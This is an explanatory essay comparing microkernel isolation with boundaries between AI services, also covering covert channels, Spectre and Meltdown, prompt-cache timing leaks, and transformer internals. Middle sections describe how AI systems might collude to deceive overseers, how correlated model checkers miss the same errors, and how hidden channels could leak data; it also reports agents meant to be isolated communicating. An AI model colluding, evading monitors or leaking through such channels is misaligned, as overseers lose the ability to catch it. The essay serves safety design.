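Evidence that microkernels could be fast came too late to influence the choice of kernel. When Härtig and colleagues published their measurements in 1997, they reported that researchers had almost completely abandoned systems built on pure microkernels. By then Linux was stable, fast and free. In 1992 it had run on the Intel computers that many people already owned, while MINIX was not free and GNU's kernel was unfinished. A lawsuit over the ownership of Unix code also slowed the free descendants of BSD, a rival version of Unix, for nearly two years.

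Drivers added to Linux's lead. The version that Härtig and colleagues used had about 105,000 lines of general kernel code and 233,000 lines of drivers. Anyone replacing Linux would have had to rewrite the drivers or, as Härtig and colleagues did, run Linux's drivers inside one large server and give up most of the separation.

Users notice a slow computer every day, but they notice a missing boundary between components only after an attack. Commercial developers also chose speed over stricter separation. Apple combines a heavily modified version of Mach with BSD code in a single kernel, and Windows also uses a mixed design.

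Microkernels have done better where a failure has serious consequences or the system has a narrow purpose. Biggs and colleagues describe QNX, a commercial microkernel system, as routine in safety-critical equipment, and mention Google's Fuchsia as a newer general-purpose system. Intel put Tanenbaum's MINIX in the small management processor that it has built into its chipsets since 2008, so the system ended up in a great many computers.

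### What crosses a boundary between AI services

Some ways of separating AI services add much more delay than others. When a harness checks a tool call against a list of rules, it runs ordinary code, which takes far less time than the model took to write the call. Messages between models are much slower. A model that produces 100 tokens a second needs five seconds to write a 500-token report for another model, which is about 15 billion cycles of a 3 GHz processor. The receiving model must also read the report, along with any background the sender had already read.

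Faster hardware can shorten these delays, but it doesn't help when a message leaves out something the receiver needs. A program that asks a file server for 4,096 bytes from a certain file has told the server everything relevant. An agent that spends an hour reading a large program and then asks another agent to fix one part of it probably hasn't passed on everything relevant.

A message written in tokens can carry far less information than a model's hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that the network updates for each token as it computes. If the vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a 500-token message carries at most 8,500 bits. If each hidden vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the vectors for 500 tokens hold about 33 million bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

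Both figures are upper limits, and the second is much too high. Real text is predictable, so it carries far fewer than 17 bits per token. Hidden vectors can't contain more information about a task than the context from which the model computed them. If the sender had read 100,000 tokens, that context held at most 1.7 million bits, which is 200 times the limit for the message. The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. One bit is enough for a yes-or-no answer, but even the best 500-token summary may not be enough to convey how a large program works.

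### The case for integrated systems

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the loss at interfaces a central objection to Drexler's picture of AI services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that services may replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone builds a single general system. But he argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an integrated system.

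One of Ngo's reasons for expecting integrated systems to win was that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations, reading and general knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass such an impression to a service for writing essays.

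He accepted that a general system might well have modules, but he objected to modules whose roles and interfaces people specify or can even understand. Networks trained as a whole were already outperforming systems with hand-designed parts, because people don't know what the best internal representations look like. He also expected different services to need similar faculties, which would make it efficient to unify them. Finally, he expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company may merge the two AIs and give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value.

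Drexler discussed these ideas with Ngo and commented on drafts of Ngo's summary. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this last scenario is dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo summarises Drexler's general answer as being that there will be little demand for unified systems because collections of services will do the same tasks as well or better. Ngo also argued that combining services for new tasks would require an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans. He guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree mainly about how much performance this division loses.

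Experiments on teams of AI agents can help answer that question if the single agent and the team get equal resources. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several sub-agents scored about 90% higher than a single agent on the company's internal tests of research tasks. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its single agents used about four times as many. The team may have done better largely because it used more tokens.

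Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, keeping the tools and token budgets the same. On financial analysis, where agents can investigate different questions separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, using a team also tended to help little or even hurt performance.

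These results suggest that Ngo was right about tasks with closely dependent steps and Drexler was right about tasks that divide naturally. They also somewhat support Ngo on trends, since teams add less as single agents improve. But the models date from 2025, and stronger ones may also coordinate better. Kim and colleagues studied teams that divide the work, with no safeguards to stop one agent from harming another, so the figures measure the overhead of separate contexts, not of security checks.

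Ngo's prediction about shared faculties has held up fairly well. Today's coding agents use general models for most tasks, and their sub-agents are often copies of the same model. This weakens the idea of a service as a specialised system, but most of the case for boundaries still holds. A harness can run two copies of a model with different permissions, just as an operating system can with two processes running the same program.

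The microkernel debate only partly supports Drexler. People once took Mach's slowness as proof that separation inherently caused high overhead, but Liedtke showed that most of the overhead was avoidable. Similar engineering may reduce the time and tokens that agents spend on messages. Liedtke only had to deliver messages faster, though, because they already contained what the receiver needed. Reducing overhead won't help when a task depends on knowledge that nobody can put into a short message.

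### Exchanging hidden states

Models could recover the lost information by exchanging hidden vectors instead of text, so that the receiver continues the computation from the sender's internal state. This is hard if the models were trained separately, because each develops its own internal representation. The twelfth number in one model's vector need not correspond to anything in another's. Developers can train an adapter for each pair of models, but the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added.

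*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes publishing an interface before anyone trains the models. The specification lists the meanings that a vector, or "packet", may express and defines a set of valid packets for each. A sender conforms if it always produces a packet from the right set. A receiver conforms if it gives the correct result for every valid packet and every later computation the specification allows. Each model can keep its own internal code, translating to and from the public format.

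Bagheri tested this by replacing a receiver's own packet with one from another model. The measure is

recovery = (p_patch − p_corrupt) ÷ (p_clean − p_corrupt),

where each p is the probability that the receiver gives to the correct answer. It has its own clean packet in the first case (p_clean), a corrupted input in the second (p_corrupt), and the other model's packet in the third (p_patch). If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the recovery is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the foreign packet worked as well as the receiver's own.

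Models that did the task well on their own could not necessarily exchange packets. Training them towards the same published meanings made substantial direct transfer possible in the cases Bagheri tried. Receivers could also combine a packet with information that arrived after the sender had produced it, so a packet can do more than deliver a finished answer. The main experiments used a small retrieval task with 192 cases and transformers with two layers and only 16 numbers per vector, so they provide little evidence about whether this would work for large language models.

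Bagheri's protocol is meant to make cooperating models compatible. As a security boundary, it would have a serious weakness, because nobody can read a packet the way they can read a message. A person can read a 500-token report, and ordinary code can require a reply to be a date or one item from a fixed list. Code can also check how many numbers a packet contains and how large they are, but these checks are almost no help in determining what the packet means to the receiving model. Bagheri notes that a specification can define the set of valid packets without providing any efficient way to test whether a packet is valid.

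A public decoder helps only a little, because the receiving model uses the whole vector and may respond to parts that the decoder ignores. A packet decoded as "the meeting is on Tuesday" could also carry traces of a hostile email that the sender read. Text can carry hidden signals too, for example through word choice, but it has much less room for them. Developers could train another network to detect bad packets, but that network would become part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker could search for packets it misclassifies.

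Ordinary code delivers each packet, so a harness could still record where it came from and treat it as untrusted. But FIDES lets its planning model act on some untrusted answers because they contain only a yes or a no, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry much more. A harness could reduce the packet to a single bit before passing it on, but that would discard the extra information the models exchanged hidden vectors to share.

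## What still gets through a boundary that holds?

A boundary between two AI services can work as designed and still let something harmful through. Suppose the service that reads a user's email may pass only a date and an amount of money to the service that makes payments. If the amount can be anything up to 9,999.99, there are a million possible amounts, so a compromised reading service can hide almost 20 bits of other information in each one without breaking any rule. Security researchers have studied leaks like this since the early 1970s, and much of what they learned applies to AI services. Other problems arise because AI services respond to the meaning of messages and often share the same training.

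### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program, which he called a service, so that it can pass information only to its caller, the customer. For example, a customer might give confidential figures to a tax program written by a stranger. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it needs the figures and might send them to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a customer who gets wrong answers can at least use them as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

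He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels use anything the system stores that the service can change and an outsider can examine. The service could simply write the figures to its owner's directory. Less obviously, some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can then send one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and its owner can read the bit by trying to write to the file.
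- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The owner has to see the bill, and the service can encode data in it.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody meant as communication. A service can alternate between heavy computation and reading from disk, and another program can detect the pattern from how fast the machine runs. Other activity adds noise, but a suitable code will still get the message through slowly.

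Later writers usually count storage channels as covert channels too.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He considered this impractical, because even routine work the operating system does for a program, such as moving its data between memory and disk, can carry a signal. His more realistic rules require that the program keep no data between calls and that any untrusted program it calls also be confined. The customer also decides what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, the customer can calculate the bill in advance from published prices, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk reads. If that takes too many resources, the customer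 can accept a leak and limit how many bits per second it carries.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Goguen and Meseguer later defined the goal exactly, as noninterference, but designers still have to find the channels.

Many of today's AI agents break the rule about memory because they keep notes that later sessions load. Their legitimate channels can also carry much more information than a bill. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill would carry a few bits or tens of bits, while a 500-token report can carry thousands of bits.

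### Leaks through shared hardware

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that used covert channels to read memory across boundaries that the hardware was supposed to enforce. Both exploit the way a fast processor guesses the outcome of a slow step and continues instead of waiting for it to finish. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results. But any data it fetched along the way stays in the cache, where a program can detect it because cached data arrives faster.

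Meltdown let programs read kernel memory on many Intel processors and a few others. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every process's page table, correctly flagged as inaccessible in user mode. When a program tried to read that memory, the affected processors acted on the flag only after letting the next few instructions use the secret value. The processor then raised a fault and discarded the results, but those instructions had already loaded a cache location that depended on the value. The program could work out the value by timing its own memory accesses.

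Spectre lets an attacker make another program leak its own data. The attacker trains the processor to guess wrongly while that program is running, so that the program briefly skips one of its own safety checks and reads something it shouldn't. The page table cannot prevent this, because the program has permission to read its own memory. The program is like a confused deputy, except that the processor's guess causes the mistake.

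The main fix for Meltdown removes most of the kernel from the page table while ordinary programs run. The processor must then switch tables on every system call, so the slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. If the switches add 400 cycles to each call on a 3 GHz processor, a program that makes 10,000 calls a second loses about 0.1% of its time, and one that makes a million loses 13%. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer then at Netflix, expected the company's cloud systems to lose between 0.1% and 6%. Later processors fixed the flaw in hardware.

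Spectre is harder to repair because processors get much of their speed from working ahead. Developers have to block it at risky points in the code, or clear the processor's record of past guesses when it switches between programs. Web browsers were especially exposed because they ran code from several websites in one process and relied on software checks to keep the sites apart. One of the best responses was to use more process isolation, even though these attacks had weakened it. Google gave each site its own process in Chrome, which increased the browser's memory use by about 10% to 13%.

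Klein and colleagues' proof for the seL4 microkernel assumed correct hardware and did not cover timing. *Time Protection* (Qian Ge and colleagues, 2019) tried to close seL4's timing channels with a general mechanism, comparable to page tables for protecting memory. The modified kernel assigns each group of programs memory that uses different parts of the shared cache. When it switches between groups, it clears the smaller caches and the processor's record of past branch predictions. It also gives each group its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code leaves traces in the cache. Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next group. Lampson had suggested the same kind of deliberate delay.

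On the Intel and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested, this closed most of the channels and slowed ordinary programs only modestly. Some timing leaks remained because the processors had no instruction that cleared all of their hidden state. Programs running at the same time on different cores could also affect each other through their shared connection to memory, which the kernel could not divide without hardware support.

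### Customers who share a prompt cache

AI providers have created a similar leak in software. A language model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first token. Many providers store the intermediate results, called the KV cache, and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which saves computation and makes the first token arrive sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

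Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then an "attacker" account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured how long the first token took. For comparison, they also timed new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if a difference that large between the two sets would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

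Timing tests detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them customers in different organisations shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into vectors for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation. The timings also revealed that OpenAI's search model processes each token using only the tokens before it, which OpenAI had never disclosed. Prompts with the same beginning but different endings can share a cache only if the model works this way.

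In the audit, the attacker's account already knew the victim's text, so the test shows that the channel exists but not how much a stranger could learn. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that a separate attack, PromptPeek, recovered other users' prompts by trying possible continuations and observing how the cache behaved.

Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users, but they can no longer benefit from each other's cached text. Many providers compromise by keeping one cache per organisation. Gu and colleagues consider the remaining risk slight, although a chief executive and a junior employee may not be entitled to see the same information. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

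A boundary around each organisation works only if the provider can tell organisations apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examines what might happen when customers use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards their requests under shared credentials. The provider could mistake all the gateway's customers for one organisation and let unrelated customers share a cache.

*Mirage* keeps the shared cache and disguises response times only when requests look like an attacker's probing. This should preserve more of the savings from sharing, but it protects only against attacks it detects, whereas separate caches work against any probing pattern.

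Batching can leak information between customers, as prompt caches can. Zhou and colleagues note that providers process several customers' requests in one batch, so one customer's requests can affect how quickly another gets a response. When a service sends its answer one token at a time, someone watching the connection can learn the length of each token, even if the connection is encrypted.

### Messages that persuade

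A message can carry more information than the rules intended, and a message in ordinary language can also change what its recipient does. A malformed request can take over an ordinary program through a bug, but that request stops working once programmers fix the bug. Unlike a file server, a language model might grant access because a request gives a convincing reason, since its usefulness depends on responding to what messages mean.

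Suppose one AI service writes a program and another reviews it before release. The two run in separate processes with separate permissions and can exchange only text. The program fails a test, and the first service explains that the test is known to be unreliable. The reviewer accepts the explanation and approves the program. If the explanation is false, the boundary has still held, because reading the explanation is part of the reviewer's job. The first service need not be hostile, since it may have misdiagnosed the failure.

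Designers can narrow the message, for example by letting a quarantined model answer only yes or no. They can also show the reviewer the program and the test results without the first service's account of them, and have ordinary code in the harness run the tests. These measures help most when the reviewer can judge the evidence without an explanation. They help less with a long plan or a research finding, where the evidence and the argument come in the same text and removing the argument may also remove what the reviewer needs.

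One service can also influence another through text that contains no argument. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal in about 12% of its answers before this training and about 60% afterwards. When the first model had learned harmful behaviour instead, some of it also passed to the second through filtered numbers.

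The transfer happened only through training, and putting the same numbers in a model's prompt did not cause it. It also largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one network rather than a hidden message that anyone could decode. A service that only reads another's messages is therefore much less exposed than one whose developers train it on them. But developers often do train models on the output of other models, and inspecting that output may not reveal the problem. Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model produced each piece of training data and by not training a model on the output of a model they distrust that shares its base model.

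### Checks that fail together

Using a second model to check the first also works less well if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of errors. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors. If the misses have a correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the probability that both checks miss an error is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

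where p is the rate at which each check misses errors. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, which is more than ten times the figure for independent checks.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Chance that the second check misses an error the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
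| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Process isolation stops a crash in one process from damaging another, but two processes running the same program will both crash on the same bad input. Even programs written separately can share failures. In a 1986 paper, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

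AI services may be especially prone to shared failures because many of them run the same model, and different models often have similar training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

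These percentages can't replace the 0.5 in the worked example because they show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A third experiment comes closer. The researchers compared twenty models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions with human ratings. Errors by two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, which Kim and colleagues describe as subjective. If a person rated a résumé oddly, every sensible model would appear to make the same error. A wrong answer key could similarly inflate the agreement on multiple-choice questions.

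The same paper tested models as graders of other models. Each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In some cases, the effect was larger for models from the grader's own company. An AI service that checks work from a similar service could approve errors it would have made itself.

A vote among many models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The vote did worse than the best model partly because it counted weaker models equally, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of shared errors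 alone. But 15 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would have a correct majority about 95% of the time, which suggests that shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy considerably.

The second check should therefore work differently from the first. A test that runs the program or a rule that compares a payment with the invoice is less likely to miss the same errors as a language model. If only a model can do the check, a model from another company with a different architecture should help somewhat, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it helps less than one might expect, especially among the best models.

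### Could separated systems collude?

Two systems can fail together by accident, but a more worrying possibility is that capable systems might deliberately cooperate to deceive their overseers. Drexler addresses this in *Reframing Superintelligence* because his proposal depends on AI systems checking one another. If advanced systems would always collude, adding more of them would add no safety. He argues that collusion is fragile and that ordinary ways of building AI systems tend to prevent it.

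He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of the argument, adds a condition about communication. The last column gives possible causes of each condition in the middle column.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | What could bring about the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | The harness can run more of them |
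| Collusion succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | The harness can block an action if any one checker objects |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Developers can train or choose different models |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | The kernel and harness can restrict channels, but covert channels remain |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly unseen | The harness can start each system without memory of earlier tasks |
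| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | The harness can limit each system's input, but not what it learned in training |

In Drexler's arrangement, several systems propose answers and others look for flaws in them. Developers reward some of these critics for finding mistakes, and any one critic can expose a deception. Each system works from a fixed model and keeps no memory between tasks, so it cannot build up an understanding with the others. Keeping no memory also meets one of Lampson's requirements for a confined program. Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers.

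He also considers a worst case, in which extremely capable systems infer that others like themselves exist and want to cooperate with them. He replies that such systems would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including judges and competitors, and would recognise that joint deception is risky. He claims only that it is possible to arrange systems so that they do not collude.

Critics commonly object that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way around the arrangement. If every system would do better by cooperating than by exposing the others, it would be overconfident to assume that human designers can stop them. Systems that understand one another well might even coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do. This objection depends on the systems having compatible goals and predicting one another accurately, and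 Drexler's conditions are meant to make both less likely. However, rewarding a critic for finding mistakes does not guarantee that it will want to find them. If training gave all the systems a shared unintended goal, their opposed roles would provide much less protection than they appear to.

In practice, the hardest condition to meet is that the systems differ. Developers often run many copies of one model because it performs best, and copies don't differ in history or goals in ways that would lead one to expose another. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even models from different companies may be less diverse than they look. For safety purposes, it seems best to count several copies of a model as a single check.

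Limiting communication is more achievable because ordinary software can enforce it, but the limits still need testing. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that dividing AI into services would avoid the main danger. He argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that either the services will all lack the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of aligning it with human purposes. He acknowledged that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's view. His objection is stronger against services that are safe only because they are narrow than against Drexler's argument about collusion, which allows each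 system to be extremely capable and relies on the others to catch it if it misbehaves. But a single system could still do serious harm if it had enough access to act before the others could stop it.

Soares also expected that developers working without such divisions would build a dangerously powerful system before a collection of services could do anything to prevent it. Even perfect boundaries between services would not resolve this objection, because the dangerous system would be outside them.

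## How do the parts of a transformer exchange information?

The boundaries between AI services separate whole models. Inside a model, the parts exchange numbers through shared storage, unlike processes, which each have their own address space. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with a feed-forward block and an attention block that contains several attention heads working in parallel.

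### Reading and adding

A transformer first looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, or list of numbers. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. It passes through all the layers, and each module adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

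If x is the vector, a module that works on one token at a time changes it as follows:

x becomes x + O · f(I · x).

The input matrix I picks out the part of x that the module reads, f is the module's calculation, and the output matrix O determines where in the vector the result goes. Suppose the vector has only four numbers and starts as (0, 0, 1, 0).

1. Module A computes the number 2 and writes along the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). The vector becomes (2, 0, 1, 0).
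2. Module B, in a later layer, reads along (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). It multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2.
3. B's calculation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it keeps 1.2. B writes along (0, 0, 0, 1), and the vector becomes (2, 0, 1, 1.2).

A's contribution stays in the stream after B reads it. Information is removed only if a later module cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. If a third module had written (0, 1, 0, 0) before B read the vector, B would have got 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, a single number that combines both contributions.

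Because modules only ever add, the input to any module is the sum of everything that came before it:

input = e + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where e is the token's starting vector and w₁ to wₙ are the vectors that the earlier modules wrote. A module in layer 2 can therefore affect one in layer 11 without help from the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues multiply the reader's input matrix by the writer's output matrix to get "virtual weights", which describe the direct connection between the two. For A and B, the product is 0.6, so B receives 60% of whatever A writes.

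The model's output works the same way. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine each token's probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers can divide each score into one contribution per module, which helps them find the modules behind a prediction.

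The equations above leave out normalisation, which modern models apply before each block reads the stream. A common version divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. In the example, the third entry stays at 1, but normalisation would scale it to 2.0 before A writes to the stream and to 0.89 afterwards. A large write in one direction therefore weakens what later modules read in all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it is mostly a variable scale factor.

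### Moving information between tokens

An attention head can read from one token's vector and write to another's, whereas Module B read from and wrote to the same vector. For each token, a head goes through four steps.

1. It multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix. The result, the query, is a short vector, with 64 numbers in GPT-2 small.
2. It multiplies the vector of each token so far, including the current one, by a key matrix to get a key for each.
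3. It scores each key by how well it matches the query, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.
4. It multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what moves and where it goes in the destination vector.

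The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the token's vector. Each neuron reads along one direction, applies a simple function, and writes along another. In a mixture of experts, the experts usually replace this block. The router and the experts it selects read the token's vector, and the model adds a weighted sum of the experts' outputs to the residual stream. The experts also process each token separately, so only attention can carry what an expert wrote for one token to other tokens.

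Heads in different layers can work together through the residual stream. Suppose a text introduces a character called Velmar, which the model splits into the tokens "Vel" and "mar", and "Vel" appears again a page later. An early head that attends to the previous token has already written into the vector for "mar" that "Vel" came before it. At the second "Vel", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches keys with this information. It gives "mar" a high weight and copies it, which makes "mar" a likely next token. Elhage and colleagues call heads like the second one induction heads. They found them in small models with two attention layers but not in models with one, because one head must read what another wrote in an earlier layer. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they can't be relying on memorized phrases.

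### More features than dimensions

A vector of 768 numbers has room for 768 directions at right angles to one another, but many more components than that use it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and so do the later layers.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is in French", that a network represents as a direction in its vectors. The network fits in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up small amounts of others, which is called interference.

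For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a component reading along its direction gets 1, and components reading along the other two get −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes this interference. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, their readers get only 0.5 each. When each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, two or more are active together in only about 0.03% of inputs, so the network rarely makes this error. When each is active in half of inputs, two or more are active together half the time, and the arrangement works much worse.

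When features were always active, the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept only as many as they had dimensions and dropped the less important ones. As features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones in superposition, at the cost of some interference. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. The hypothesis explains well how so many modules can share so few dimensions, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a large model to check it against.

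### Measuring a possible connection

Some modules write along directions that a given reader strongly picks up, and others write along directions it mostly misses. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2021, and Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended it to every kind of module under the name coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ × ‖W‖).

W is the writer's matrix, R is the reader's matrix, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For module A, W is (1, 0, 0, 0), which has norm 1. For module B, R is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), which has norm √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The product of R and W is 0.6, so C = 0.6 ÷ (1 × 1) = 0.6. When each module uses only one direction, C is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring its sign. When the modules use several directions, C² is an average of the squared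 cosines that gives more weight to the directions each module uses most.

Even unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. If the writer's and reader's directions are random, C² averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the chance level of C is 1/√d. In four dimensions this is 0.5, so the 0.6 between A and B is unremarkable. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.036, and a coupling of 0.6 is about 17 times as high.

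The coefficient C measures selective alignment, not how much information can pass. If a writer and a reader both used all 768 dimensions equally, the reader could receive everything the writer wrote, but C would equal its chance level. Some information can pass directly unless C is zero.

### A map of every pair

Wang calculated C for every pair of modules in which one comes early enough to affect the other. The study covers three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Because every neuron counts as a module, GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs and the largest Pythia about 130 billion. Wang found shortcuts that reduced the calculation for the largest model to 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

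An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, and the results for GPT-2 small's 9,504 pairs of heads differ considerably across the three. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance.

| What the earlier head's output affects | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| The later head's keys, which help decide where it looks | 55% | 34% |
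| The later head's query, which sets what it looks for | 61% | 27% |
| The later head's values, which it copies to another token | 25% | 65% |

Averaged over the three routes, 70% to 89% of head pairs in each model were this far from chance, compared with 2% to 3% on either side in models with random weights, so training must have produced the pattern. In the two Pythia models whose training Wang traced, couplings above chance appeared within the first thousand steps, and couplings below chance developed later. However, the two-standard-deviation threshold tests whether a coupling is accidental, and even a small departure from chance can pass it.

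Neurons also connect more than chance would predict. In GPT-2 small, random directions would give about 14 neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2, but Wang found 140,927. These pairs are still a small fraction of the roughly 620 million total, most of which have cosines near what chance would give.

To find groups of heads, Wang applied a stricter test that kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between GPT-2 small's 144 heads, then ran an algorithm that looks for densely connected clusters. It found five communities, each spread over at least eight of the model's twelve layers. Without using any information about what the heads do, the algorithm put all five heads that earlier methods identify as induction heads in the same community of 30.

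Wang tested whether this community was responsible for copying. Each test prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model can predict the second half only by copying, so the improvement in its predictions from the first half to the second measures its ability to copy. Wang froze the output of the community's 30 heads at its average value, which removed 94.7% of this improvement. Freezing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The effect also appeared in larger models, but the community there can include more than half the heads in a layer, which makes the finding less precise.

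### Deleting two dimensions

Wang also looked for the directions in the stream that matter most to the heads as a whole. The method adds up how strongly each head, and the matrices at the model's input and output, use every direction, and takes the top ten. It then selects the two with the highest ratio of information about a token's position to information about its identity, since induction depends on position. For the Pythia models, which have no separate table of positions, this last step used activations recorded while the model ran, not weights alone.

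Wang deleted the two directions by subtracting the part of the vector along them before each layer and before the final output. This removed 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models. In Pythia-6.9B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, deleting the two directions removed 89.5%, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. Wang left out GPT-Neo-125M because even deleting random directions destroyed most of its copying ability.

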